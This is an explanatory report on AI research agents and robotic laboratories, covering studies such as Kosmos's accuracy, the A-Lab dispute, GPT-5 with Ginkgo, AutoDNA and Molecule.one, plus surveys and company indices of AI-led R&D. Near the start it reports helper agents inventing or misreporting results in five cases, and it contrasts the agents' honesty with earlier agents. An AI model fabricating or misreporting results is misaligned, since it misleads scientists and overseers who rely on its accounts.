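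Both agents had access to AI reviewers, which identified many of the flaws that the human experts later raised. Their own reviewing agent never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again, even though both had more than half of their model budget left at the end.

That pattern suggests that an AI reviewer could help an agent recognise bad research. However, Kirgis and colleagues note that both papers were bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewers were recognising quality or would have rejected any paper. Finding out would require testing the reviewers on good papers as well.

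When the team repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, the agent made better use of real data but again failed to produce an original contribution. It also spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with most of its time left. The failures therefore probably don't come only from the first model or its software.

The results also call for caution because the study covered only two questions, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the study's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, a bias they disclose. The researchers had no access to Anthropic's strongest model for this kind of work, and newer models have since appeared. However, the agents also concluded in their own reviews that the papers fell short, so the rejections did not depend only on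 the human reviewers' taste.

The newer agents were much more honest about failure than Trehan and Chopra's. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught all five. They found no attempt to hide bad results, and the agents dropped attractive claims when experiments contradicted them. The two studies used different tasks and software, so comparing them gives only a rough measure of progress. Still, the later agents had largely overcome the practical failures that stopped three of the four earlier projects, and their papers failed because of poor research decisions.

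### How accurate is Kosmos?

In data analysis, the evidence already exists and the system has to work out what it shows. Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data in several sciences. Some of its developers also built Robin. A scientist gives Kosmos a dataset and a research objective, and it can then run for up to 12 hours (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues, 2025, *Kosmos*).

In each cycle, Kosmos gives up to ten tasks to agents that analyse the data or search the literature. It then adds summaries of their results to a shared record, called a world model, and uses that record to choose the next tasks. Agents can therefore build on each other's findings without reading all of each other's work. An average run involves 166 data-analysis tasks and 36 literature tasks, about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. At the end, Kosmos writes three or four reports in which each statement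 cites either a paper or the code behind it.

To measure accuracy, Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three reports they considered representative. Experts tried to confirm each statement through their own analysis or literature search, without seeing the code or papers Kosmos cited. The statement counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Basis of the statement | Supported | Accuracy |
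|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Synthesis of the two | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All statements | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

Experts rejected synthesis statements most often, which the overall figure does not show. This is the most important weakness, because scientists usually turn to a report's synthesis to learn what the results mean. Experts judged only 19 of these statements, so the true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and the range would be wider if errors cluster within a report. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference from data analysis, but measuring its size would require repeating the test on more reports.

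One published example shows how an interpretation can go beyond sound analysis. Kosmos received unpublished measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice. The researchers who had collected them knew that cooling protected the mice's brains from injury and wanted to know which chemical changes might explain it. Kosmos found that the cooled brains appeared to be recycling nucleotides, the building blocks of DNA and RNA, which was also the researchers' explanation. Nine of its 15 leading molecules matched theirs, and its estimates of how much the molecules had changed were almost identical to theirs.

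Kosmos then tried to rule out that the brains were making new nucleotides. Its calculation worked, but the dataset recorded how much of each molecule was present at one moment, and such amounts can't show how quickly cells are making it. Answering the question required another experiment, and Mitchener and colleagues accept that Kosmos could not draw a definite conclusion.

The Kosmos paper highlights seven discoveries. Three reproduce findings that Kosmos had not seen, and the paper describes the other four as new contributions to the literature. One of the four is statistical evidence that high levels of a particular protein in the blood may reduce scarring of the heart. As with the liver drugs, researchers would still need to test this in cells, animals or patients.

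Academic collaborators estimated that a full run of Kosmos did work that would have taken them about six months. Mitchener and colleagues separately estimated 4.1 months, allowing 15 minutes for each paper and two hours for each analysis. On those assumptions, reading takes up more than half of the time, although few scientists would read 1,500 full papers for one project. The calculation measures how much activity Kosmos replaced, not how much it discovered.

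### Execution and judgement

In mathematics, machine learning and data analysis, the systems carry out research steps more reliably than they choose the steps or interpret the results. An exact verifier hides much of this weakness. AlphaEvolve can try changes to a program without first assessing whether they are sensible, because its evaluator rejects those that aren't. An agent designing a machine-learning study has no equivalent check on whether its dataset is too small to justify abandoning an idea.

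Part of the difference may come from the grading. Experts can agree more easily on whether code runs than on whether a paper is original or an interpretation is sound, so a low score for judgement may sometimes reflect disagreement among the experts. That could explain why some of Kosmos's statements were rejected. It doesn't explain well why an agent tests an idea on a few convenient examples and then rejects it, though Kirgis and his co-authors disagree among themselves about whether to call this a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to fix on early conclusions.

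How much this weakness matters depends on the type of research. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI development may not require agents to handle open-ended questions, because many improvements come from raising a score that people have already chosen. Developers report that agents have beaten human baselines on such tasks, including speeding up the training of small language models. However, METR measured only small gains when it started from a version that was already heavily optimised. If most progress comes from tasks like these, agents could speed up AI research considerably even if they still cannot write a good paper about it.

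## Systems that run laboratory experiments

A coding agent can start an experiment by running a file, but a laboratory agent also needs a way to carry out its plan physically and get the results back. A self-driving laboratory does this with five parts: a planner that decides what to try, software that translates the plan into machine instructions, robots that carry them out, instruments that measure the outcome, and an update step that uses the measurements to choose the next run.

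Suppose the plan is to test a drug for liver scarring at four doses. A biologist could act on that, but a robot needs instructions that specify which wells hold the cells, how much liquid to draw from which tube, how fast to release it so that the cells don't wash away, and when the incubator is free. Jiang and colleagues (2026) built a system called ProtoPilot to translate plans into such instructions. They point out that the biological aim, the quantities and the limits of each device must stay consistent from the plan to the code, so a plausible written protocol isn't enough. They test this with 294 tasks in molecular and synthetic biology and score, among other things, whether the instructions are valid for the devices.

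Even starting an instrument can be awkward for a robot, because manufacturers design most instruments for people. Scientific American reports that A-Lab's team once had to attach a fake finger to a machine so that the robots could switch it on.

The update step saves the most work when there are many combinations of conditions. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories*, a review of the technology, describes a 2021 system that improved an enzyme test after trying only 7% of the possible combinations.

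### Adam and Eve

The robot scientist Adam already had all of these parts. Ross King and his colleagues described its design in 2004 and reported its discoveries in 2009. Adam studied baker's yeast. Biologists knew that yeast cells carry out certain chemical reactions but did not know which genes encode the enzymes that catalyze them.

*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (King, 2026) explains that Adam represented the background biology and the competing hypotheses in formal logic. It chose experiments to help distinguish between the hypotheses, ran them with robots, and used the results to update the probability of each hypothesis. A typical experiment measured how well yeast grew without a particular gene. If the strain grew poorly until Adam supplied a nutrient that a certain enzyme helps to make, the missing gene became a stronger candidate for encoding that enzyme.

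One can write the revision with Bayes' rule:

P(A | result) = P(result | A) × P(A) / P(result)

Here P(A) is the probability, before the experiment, that gene A is the right one. In an invented example, three candidates are equally likely, and the observed growth pattern would occur 90% of the time if gene A were the right one and 10% of the time otherwise. The probability of A then rises from 33% to 82%, since 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) is 0.82. The other two candidates fall to 9% each, so Adam would next look for an experiment that could rule out A.

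*Automated Biomedical Research Laboratories* reports that people later confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments. This confirmation matters more than the robots' speed, because a fault in Adam's equipment or software would probably not have affected the manual experiments. But Adam's cycle of forming and testing hypotheses worked only because the hypotheses all had much the same form, linking a gene to an enzyme, and growth measurements could test them.

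Eve, which followed in 2015, looked for drugs. It used machine learning to pick the compounds most likely to work instead of testing every one in a collection, and it identified an anticancer compound with potential activity against malaria. King, who built both systems, regards Adam as the ancestor of AI scientists and Eve as the ancestor of self-driving laboratories, because Adam's task was to explain something and Eve's was to find the best candidate. Most recent systems are closer to Eve.

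### The dispute over A-Lab

A-Lab makes inorganic materials by mixing powders and baking them in furnaces. It identifies the product by X-ray diffraction, which works because the way a crystal scatters X-rays depends on how its atoms are arranged.

In 2023, Nathan Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days of continuous operation. People had taken the targets, which were predicted to be stable, from large sets of calculations by the Materials Project and Google DeepMind. Software trained on published recipes suggested how to make each target, and when a recipe failed, another program used the results so far to suggest another. The paper presented the 41 as novel compounds.

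Josh Leeman and other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, then went through the diffraction data for every claimed success. In a critique published in *PRX Energy* in 2024, they concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. Their main objections were that the automated fitting of the diffraction patterns was unreliable, so the data often didn't establish what A-Lab had made, and that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known materials that A-Lab had misidentified as new.

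The second objection is that a program can mistake a known, disordered material for a new, ordered compound. A predicted compound may contain two similar metals, each with its own set of positions in the crystal. In a furnace, the metals often scatter at random over both sets. Chemists may have described that disordered material decades ago, but a calculation that assumes perfect order will still list the ordered version as new. The diffraction patterns of the two versions can be too similar for the program to tell them apart.

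Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, acknowledged that a person could analyse the patterns better than the software had, but defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which had mixed, heated and measured the samples largely as intended, but a weaker one of the discoveries, which depended on the software's analysis.

The researchers eventually corrected the paper. IT之家, a Chinese technology news site, gives the later count as 36 materials out of 57. The original title included the phrase "accelerated synthesis of novel materials", but the title later changed, and an essay published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences cites a version ending in "inorganic materials".

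The correction removed the word "novel" and five successes, lowering the success rate from 71% to 63%. Removing "novel" was the bigger concession, because the success rate measures how often A-Lab made the material it was aiming for, and a laboratory could score 100% without making anything new. The case also shows a risk in letting one system both run experiments and interpret them. If the software mistakes another product for the target, it records a failure as a success and stops looking for a better recipe.

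### A cheaper protein

Identification was less of a problem in a project by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a Boston company with a large robotic laboratory, because the team already knew which protein it wanted. The team aimed to make the protein more cheaply by cell-free protein synthesis, which extracts the protein-making machinery from cells and runs it in a tube. The machinery needs DNA instructions and a mixture of other ingredients, and the proportions strongly affect how much protein it makes.

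GPT-5 designed mixtures for producing protein, Ginkgo's robots made them, and GPT-5 used the results to design the next round. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Che, Thavarajah and colleagues) reports a 40% lower cost per gram than the previous best and 27% more protein per litre. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) gives the new cost as $422 per gram, down from the $698 reported by Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford.

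The cost per gram is the cost of a litre of mixture divided by the grams of protein it yields. The higher yield alone would have cut this cost by 21% (1 − 1/1.27). If both figures describe the same mixture, its ingredients must also have cost about 23% less per litre. In that case, roughly half of the reduction came from the higher yield and half from spending less on ingredients.

It is harder to say how much GPT-5 contributed to this. Buntz reports that performance jumped most in the third step, when the team gave GPT-5 internet access, a computer and data-analysis tools. In that step, it could also draw on the Jewett laboratory's preprint about the benchmark. At the same time, people at Ginkgo introduced a better DNA template and a better cell extract. The paper attributes the jump to all these changes together. Testing GPT-5's final mixture with the old DNA and extract, and an older mixture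 with the new ones, would help separate the contributions.

The project tested more than 36,000 different mixtures. Scientific American's *AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology* says this took two months, whereas Buntz says six. When the preprint came out, Jewett told the magazine, "Honestly, it's a pretty big deal." His opinion carries some weight because the system had beaten his laboratory's record. But Yellowstone Public Radio's *Scientists are teaching AI-powered robots to run lab experiments* (2026) noted that the paper had not been peer reviewed.

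People chose the problem and decided that GPT-5 should vary the reaction's composition and minimise dollars per gram. Reshma Shetty, a co-founder of Ginkgo, told Buntz that people are "still good at picking the scientific questions". GPT-5 worked out the details within the limits people had set. The division of labour resembles AlphaEvolve's, except that a robotic laboratory replaces the program that scores each candidate.

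### Eleven thousand operations on DNA

AutoDNA, at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, handles a longer chain of steps. Wu, Wang and colleagues released a preprint in 2025, *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering*, and published the finished work in *Nature* in November 2026.

In most automated laboratories, experts configure the instruments and fix the procedure in advance, and the AI helps with one part, such as analysing data. In AutoDNA, each instrument instead has a plain-language description of what it can do and a standard way to call it from code. IT之家's *上海交大构建 AI 原生科学实验室 AutoDNA 装置* explains that this hides the differences between machine models, so AI agents can combine instruments without knowing each manufacturer's commands. Separate agents search the literature, choose reagents, design the protocol, write the code and analyse the results. A scheduler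 keeps track of which instruments are free and which steps can't wait.

The main demonstration stored digital data in DNA. The system converted the data into a sequence of DNA's four bases, made the DNA, stored it, read the sequence back and reconstructed the data. 中村 (2026), in *AIは、実験室でどこまで働けるか*, reports that the process took 11,382 instrument operations and recovered the data without errors, on a platform that can coordinate more than 20 kinds of equipment. Even at a rate of one fatal error per 10,000 operations, most attempts at a run this long would fail.

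The team knew exactly what it had stored, so it could determine whether the process had worked by comparing the recovered data with the original. Most biology experiments lack such a check, and A-Lab had no original to compare its powders with. AutoDNA's result is therefore strong evidence that the system can coordinate a long procedure, although DNA storage normally includes redundancy, so the data can be recovered perfectly even if some operations are imperfect. The result provides little evidence about whether the system could interpret an ambiguous measurement.

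### A wider range of yeast experiments

King's group, now at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, has returned to studying yeast with an updated version of Eve. It combines language models with automated reasoning and uses information about the yeast's genome and metabolism, along with earlier studies. According to the university's own announcement, *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026), the system identifies questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its model of the yeast.

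Language models let the system consider a broader range of questions than Adam could, while formal reasoning is meant to keep its answers tied to known biology. The researchers claim autonomy in the announcement's title but are more cautious in the text, where they expect such systems to take over routine cycles of proposing and testing hypotheses while people set the priorities and interpret the wider significance of the results.

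### Two cylinders in a water tunnel

A physics experiment shows more clearly how results can shape the next run. *Towards an AI Fluid Scientist* (Feng, Ye and Fan, 2025) describes a language model connected to a water tunnel at Westlake University in China. Two cylinders stand in the current, one behind the other. Eddies from the front cylinder make the rear one vibrate, a problem that also occurs in offshore platforms and heat exchangers. A motor can also shake the front cylinder, and sensors record how the rear one responds.

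The agent expected that shaking the front cylinder at about 0.6 cycles per second, the rear one's natural frequency, would make the rear one vibrate more. It planned four rounds of experiments:

1. In 20 runs, the vibration unexpectedly weakened at 0.7 to 0.8 cycles per second. The agent had left out runs with the front cylinder still, so it had no proper baseline.
2. It added the baseline and tested 48 combinations of water speed, frequency and amplitude.
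3. In 34 runs, some of them in steps of only 0.02 cycles per second, it located the strongest effect at 0.82, where the vibration fell by 74%.
4. It used 20 more runs to fill gaps and check that the same frequency worked with the cylinders at different distances.

The agent needed 122 runs, out of more than 3,000 possible combinations. It noticed that its plan lacked the baseline and corrected it, though a competent student would have included the baseline from the start. In this mode, people chose among the agent's hypotheses and plans and judged its results. In a more automated mode, the system proposes five hypotheses, a person picks one, and an evaluation agent decides when the evidence is good enough.

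Water tunnel experiments are easy to repeat because they use up no samples, but their measurements still need checking against something outside the system. When the agent repeated a classic experiment with one cylinder, the cylinder's peak vibration was 0.79 diameters, compared with 1.0 to 1.2 in the original work. Feng and colleagues describe this as 87% agreement, although 0.79 is 21% below the bottom of that range. The difference may come from the apparatus, and an evaluation agent that sees only the tunnel's data would have trouble noticing such a bias.

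### A month of chemistry

Molecule.one, a company that develops AI for chemistry, has built a robotic laboratory that AI models can use and an agent called Maria that runs it. In June 2026, the company reported a project with OpenAI on Chan–Lam coupling, a reaction that forms bonds between carbon and nitrogen. According to OpenAI, these bonds are common in medicines, but the reaction gives low yields with primary sulfonamides, an important family of molecules.

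GPT-5.4 suggested working on those molecules and proposed that a mild oxidant would help. Maria turned the idea into experiments and ran 10,080 reactions over two rounds. According to R&D World's *OpenAI and Molecule.one report a near-autonomous AI chemist*, the average yield rose from 16.6% to 25.2%. Chemists then repeated the reaction by hand, at a larger scale, for 14 pairs of starting materials. The yield improved for 11 pairs and more than doubled for eight. These manual reactions are better evidence than thousands more robotic ones would have been, because they show that the improvement does not depend on the robots or on tiny volumes.

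The company's next project, with Google, gave the AI more freedom and went less smoothly. It began on 2 October 2026 and combined Maria with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. People asked the system to look for valuable new reagents that would make new reactions possible, but left the choice of reaction to the AI. They also asked it to carry out all the steps in one container to save money.

The system produced an idea and a detailed plan within three days. It proposed removing a single nitrogen atom from a molecule so that two common building blocks would join through a carbon–carbon bond. Many drugs contain structures of this kind, and chemists value being able to change one atom in a molecule's core without rebuilding the rest.

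On 12 October, Maria took 30 minutes to plan 384 experiments. Chemists adjusted the plan, and the robots started two days later. After another six days, the analysis showed that the reactions had produced some promising intermediates but had not removed the nitrogen atom as planned.

Chemists examined the products and found the cause. Two of the starting materials, present in almost all of the 384 experiments, reacted badly with each other. Neither the chemists nor the AI had predicted this.

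Running many experiments did not help, because nearly all of them shared the same flaw. A pilot of ten reactions, with careful analysis of the products, might have exposed the problem using far less material. But a small pilot could also have missed the one experiment that succeeded, which did not contain the incompatible pair and so showed that the underlying idea was still worth pursuing.

The chemists ran some confirmatory experiments and handed the work back to Gemini and Maria, which planned a new round without the problem material. In that round, 37 of 96 attempts succeeded. In the last round, the robots ran seven reactions in a single container, and six worked. By 1 November, the team had shown that the reaction worked with a wide range of starting compounds, and it published a preprint.

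The increase in success rate from 39% to 86% is not good evidence that the system learned between rounds. The last round had only seven attempts, and with six successes the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. The biggest change between the first and second rounds also came from a discovery made by people. UA.News' *Google and Molecule.one use AI to find a chemical reaction* reports that the system misinterpreted some of the papers it cited, as systems that work only from documents also do.

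Human approval wasn't a reliable safeguard either. Chemists reviewed and changed the plan before the robots started, but they missed the incompatible pair. They rescued the project by investigating afterwards, using measurements that were not part of the plan.

### Who did what

The table divides the work in these projects. "Failures" includes both hypotheses that turned out wrong and equipment that stopped working.

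| System | Who set the goal | Who chose the experiments | What human hands did | Who diagnosed failures | Who confirmed the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | Adam | Restocking and upkeep | Adam, for failed hypotheses | People, by hand |
| A-Lab | People, using computed predictions | Software | Restocking and repairs | Software for recipes, people for many robot faults | Software, until outside chemists disputed it |
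| GPT-5 and Ginkgo | People | GPT-5, within set limits | Improved the DNA and cell extract | GPT-5, from each round's data | Ginkgo's own measurements |
| AutoDNA | People | Agents | Restocking and maintenance | Agents, from the results | A comparison with the original data |
| Water tunnel (automated mode) | A person, from five AI proposals | Agents | Nothing during the runs | An analysis agent | An evaluation agent |
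| Molecule.one and OpenAI | GPT-5.4, prompted by scientists | GPT-5.4 and Maria, with human approval | Repeated reactions for 14 pairs | GPT-5.4, by reanalysing the data | Chemists, by hand |
| Molecule.one and Google | Gemini and Maria, from a broad brief | Gemini and Maria, with chemists' changes | Examined products and ran extra tests | Chemists | Mostly further robotic runs |

Choosing experiments is the most automated of these tasks. Software did all or most of it in every project, including Adam's. AI has also begun to set the goal, and in both Molecule.one projects it picked the reaction.

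Diagnosis is less automated than it looks. When A-Lab's recipe failed or GPT-5's mixture made little protein, the software tried another one, as its designers had built it to do, without having to identify the cause of the failure. When Molecule.one's ingredients clashed, people had to find the explanation, which nobody had listed in advance.

The table's last column varies the most. Repeating an experiment by hand, or comparing its results exactly with known data, can catch errors that a laboratory's own instruments repeat in every run. The water tunnel's evaluation agent does not protect against these errors. Developers wrote most of the accounts used for the table, and they may not have recorded every small repair.

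### What these laboratories still can't do

None of these systems can set up a laboratory for a new kind of experiment. AutoDNA can rearrange the steps of its DNA work, but to study liver scarring it would need people to buy other instruments, connect them and describe them to the agents. People also have to refill the reagents and maintain the machines. Jason Kelly, Ginkgo's chief executive, told Scientific American that his laboratory is roughly where Waymo's self-driving cars were five years ago. Kelly is selling the technology, but his comparison fits in at least one respect, because self-driving cars first worked in areas that people had carefully mapped.

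Automating an existing laboratory is especially hard. Piotr Byrski, who runs Molecule.one, told TechCrunch, according to IT之家, that ordinary laboratory routines depend on small details people handle without noticing. Automating one step exposes those details and creates a bottleneck at the next. His company avoided this by designing the hardware and the AI together. Most laboratories can't do that, and automation of any kind is rare in them.

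Automated systems can run experiments on living cells. *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* describes a 2022 system that tested 143 ways of culturing cells from behind the retina, growing and handling them over a long period without contaminating them. The drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on cells, according to Scientific American. No system in the table gave a drug to an animal or a patient.

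Robots can't make up for a shortage of good ideas, either. Andrew Beam of Lila Sciences, which builds AI for scientific reasoning, told Scientific American that most discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize are limited by intelligence and not by the number of experiments. Beam has a commercial interest in this claim, but Molecule.one's 384 reactions support a modest version of it, since one chemist who recognised the incompatibility in advance would have helped more than a faster robot.

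It is still unclear whether AI can choose worthwhile research questions. Gemini and Maria picked a goal that chemists already valued, after people had told them to look for valuable reagents and inexpensive methods. This shows that the system can recognise what a field considers important. Testing whether it can find an important question that the field has overlooked would require a much looser brief and experts who judge the question before anyone knows the answer.

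## Surveys and records of use

The projects in the last section show what AI systems can do when developers build a study around them. Surveys and companies' internal records are better evidence of what scientists hand over to AI in ordinary work, although many of the organisations that publish them sell AI or laboratory software. The word "use" can also mean anything from polishing a sentence to delegating a month of analysis.

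### Reading, editing and coding

In March 2026 the publisher Springer Nature surveyed 10,480 researchers in 117 countries or economies. Its announcement, *Early-career researchers lead shift towards AI-first discovery in research workflows* (2026), reports that nearly half of them frequently use AI to gather information and edit text, and that fewer use it to review papers. It does not define "frequently". Frequent use was about 48% among researchers with under three years' experience and 34% among those with 20 years or more. These figures fit an overall rate of nearly half only if researchers in between use AI even more than the newcomers, or if Springer Nature combined the tasks differently. The company sells access to research papers, and its announcement stresses that AI tools need "trusted content".

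Finished papers also contain traces of AI use. *Quo Vadis?* cites estimates from September 2024 that AI-assisted writing accounted for as much as 22% of published work in computer science and about 9% in mathematics. These estimates don't depend on authors disclosing their AI use, but they are based only on wording, so they would miss a paper whose author used AI for the analysis but wrote the text unaided.

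Social scientists mostly use AI for code. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, conducted in February and March. When asked, "Have you previously used genAI models to aid your research process?", 81% said yes. Only 20% said they used a coding assistant integrated into the command line, such as Claude Code, more than once a week.

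The wording accounts for part of that gap, because trying a chatbot once counts as using AI, but using an agent counts only if it happens every week. Anthropic also left out people who run agents only from general desktop programs. Use varied by field, with 39% of economists using coding agents, compared with 4% of education researchers. Nearly all the agent users (97%) had AI write code for data analysis, as did 77% of the other AI users. Only a third of all AI users had ever used it to draft prose.

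Agent users reported posting about 75% more working papers over six months than others in the same discipline and career stage, but did not submit more new papers to journals. They may have been more productive before they took up agents, and Anthropic is running a randomised experiment to find out. Anthropic, which sells Claude Code, recruited people for a study that offered free accounts, which probably attracted those who were curious about AI. The true share of social scientists using agents in early 2026 was therefore probably below 20%.

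Scientists who delegate coding to AI still have to judge the code. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) analyses 527 written accounts from a 2025 survey of scientists who program. It notes that they often write code to explore data or simulate things that nobody can observe, so they may have no known answer to compare with the program's output.

### What AI companies report about their own research

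AI companies report delegating much more of their research to AI than social scientists do. In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development its models perform. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, the level Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so about two thirds was at AL3. None was at AL5, where the AI would also have to identify the problem and deploy the solution.

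"Leads" can therefore apply even when a person chose the task. Agents could lead a quarter of such work and still do poorly at open-ended research, as they did in tests by Kirgis and colleagues.

Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records. Its own models made the ratings, as the company acknowledges in its September post on measuring the pace of AI development. A model might mistake an agent's confident progress report for finished work, and it cannot rate conversations in a corridor, because they leave no record.

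The same month, OpenAI said in *Research acceleration* that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct the system and set the priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully. That figure leaves out failed tasks, so agents completed fewer than half of all tasks of that length without help.

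OpenAI also reports that its researchers ran more experiments per person in August 2026 than in any month since it began counting in January 2025. The increase doesn't necessarily mean they produced more knowledge. It coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI acknowledges that its computing power had also grown.

Nobody outside the companies has measured Anthropic's 26% or tested OpenAI's claim. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* describes the closest thing, a METR study of how fast Anthropic is progressing. METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research and development, though it considered that share very uncertain. Staff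 still used the models mainly as assistants.

METR's estimate is more independent than the index, but readers can't fully check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR thought would best support its conclusions, to protect confidential information. METR also warned that its measure relies on tasks that are easy to verify and may exaggerate the improvement. Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at the time, so it had a financial interest in appearing to progress quickly.

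Some employees gave much higher estimates in informal Slack polls, putting their own speed-up at as much as 12 times. That doesn't necessarily contradict METR, because under Amdahl's law, making 55% of the work 12 times faster would only roughly double overall speed.

Anthropic's October study of its own workplace suggests that some of the remaining time goes to waiting for people. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that agents spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. Even so, by August the agents that employees directed were logging six times as many hours as the employees. *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026) explains that these hours measure computation and tool use, not useful work. On some teams, reading everything Claude produced in interactive sessions could take more than half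 the working week.

Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access comparable to that of its own employees. The evaluators could provide better evidence by rating a sample of the same work and comparing their ratings with the models'.

### One per cent in the wet lab

Bench scientists seem to hand over much less work to AI. The Pistoia Alliance, a non-profit that promotes collaboration in life-science research, polled people at its European conference in April 2026. The headline of its *London 2026 Conference Press Release* (2026) reported that "just 1% see value in the wet lab", a laboratory where people handle liquids, chemicals and cells.

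| Where respondents saw benefits from AI | Share |
|---|---|
| Regulatory submissions and reporting | 54% |
| Research analysis | 21% |
| Automating scientific workflows and experiments | 13% |
| R&D leadership | 4% |
| Wet lab | 1% |

The release does not give the question's wording, but respondents probably had to choose one answer, because the shares add up to 93% and the release describes the 54% as naming the teams that see "the greatest benefits". If so, 1% is the share who put the wet lab first, and someone who chose regulatory submissions might also find AI useful there. R&D World nevertheless cited the poll as showing that only 1% of life-science professionals report AI having value in the wet lab.

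About 300 people attended the conference, so the 1% represents three people at most. The sessions covered data standards, late-stage research, machine learning and regulatory submissions, which may have attracted few people who work at a bench. In the poll, 69% said their organisations had no clear way to measure whether AI reduces the cost or time of drug research, so many of the answers were probably impressions. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy that advises companies on AI, sponsored the poll.

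Even the 54% figure is weak evidence of how far research has been automated. Drafting a regulatory submission is work with documents, but it mostly involves reporting what a company has already found rather than forming new hypotheses about, for example, liver scarring.

A survey by Cenevo (2026), which sells software for connecting laboratory systems, also found little use of agents. Of 113 life-science professionals who answered in January, 57% used AI for data analysis, but only 5%, about six people, had agents in regular production use. Another 27% were exploring or testing them. A third of laboratories still relied on manual operations, which an agent can't control without new equipment.

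Christian Baber of the Pistoia Alliance offered one explanation in *Pistoia Alliance on why 69% of life sciences firms can't measure AI's impact* (Buntz, 2026). He said that language models bring the most value in searching and report writing, and that scientists don't want to give up control completely. He also said that companies have AI write code that converts data from one instrument's format to another's, then test the code and run it without the AI. The poll could easily have missed this use, because a scientist who benefits from the code every day may not think of it as AI in the wet lab.

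Managers may also be unaware of some use. In a Sapio Sciences survey of 150 scientists, 45% used public AI tools through personal accounts (Buntz 2026, *Sapio survey finds 45% of scientists using unauthorized AI tools*). Sapio sells electronic laboratory notebooks with built-in AI, so it has a commercial interest in the finding.

Low use can have causes other than AI's inability to do the work. In June 2024, the Max Planck and Fraunhofer societies, two German research organisations, invited all their employees to answer a survey about AI tools. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition (2025) analysed answers from 6,215 researchers, who were broadly representative of the two organisations. Those who made limited use of AI most often cited legal uncertainty, their own lack of knowledge, and data protection. The answers are old, but such barriers can persist after the technology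 has improved.

### Experiments too rare to automate

Laboratory automation faces another barrier, which better language models might not remove. Singhal of Benchling told R&D World that he divides experiments into rough thirds: repetitive assays that laboratories can automate in-house, work they can send to outside contractors, and one-off experiments that may never repay the cost of automating them. These proportions are his estimate, and Benchling sells software to the scientists who would keep doing the one-off experiments.

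If setting up a procedure on a robot takes *F* hours and each run then saves *s* hours of human work, the laboratory breaks even after *F*/*s* runs. With invented figures of 200 hours for set-up and four hours saved per run, that is 50 runs. A laboratory that runs the procedure every week breaks even within a year, but one that needs it only three times loses 188 hours.

Merck rebuilt its testing of patient samples from vaccine trials around automated workflows on Benchling's platform and reported a tenfold gain in efficiency. The system supports more than 1.1 million samples, so even a very expensive set-up would cost little per sample.

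Singhal's argument can be extended. One-off work could be a third of all experiments and still include most of the different procedures scientists use. A biologist studying scarring in the liver of an unusual fish might have to devise a method for keeping its cells alive, use that method for a month and never need it again. On this view, laboratories will automate one assay at a time, beginning with those they run most often, and scientists will spend the time they save on the remaining procedures. Automating the rare ones would require robots with general manual skill.

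Two developments could weaken this argument by lowering the cost of setting up a procedure. Laboratories can share a facility, or AI can do much of the preparation. With the same invented numbers, the effects would be:

| Arrangement | Set-up per laboratory | Runs needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| One laboratory, people do the set-up | 200 hours | 50 |
| Ten laboratories share the set-up | 20 hours | 5 |
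| One laboratory, AI does 90% of the set-up | 20 hours | 5 |
| Ten laboratories share, AI does 90% | 2 hours | 1 |

Ginkgo opened its Cloud Lab in March 2026. R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them* describes an AI agent there that reads a protocol written in plain language and immediately gives a price for running it on Ginkgo's robots. If hundreds of laboratories each need a procedure once a year, their combined demand could keep a shared robot busy.

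Sharing doesn't help with a procedure that only one laboratory needs. Some samples don't ship well, and a scientist who adjusts an experiment while watching the cells may find it hard to write the procedure in advance. AI can help with rare procedures more directly by writing robot instructions from a description, as AutoDNA's agents do, but only if someone has already connected the right instruments.

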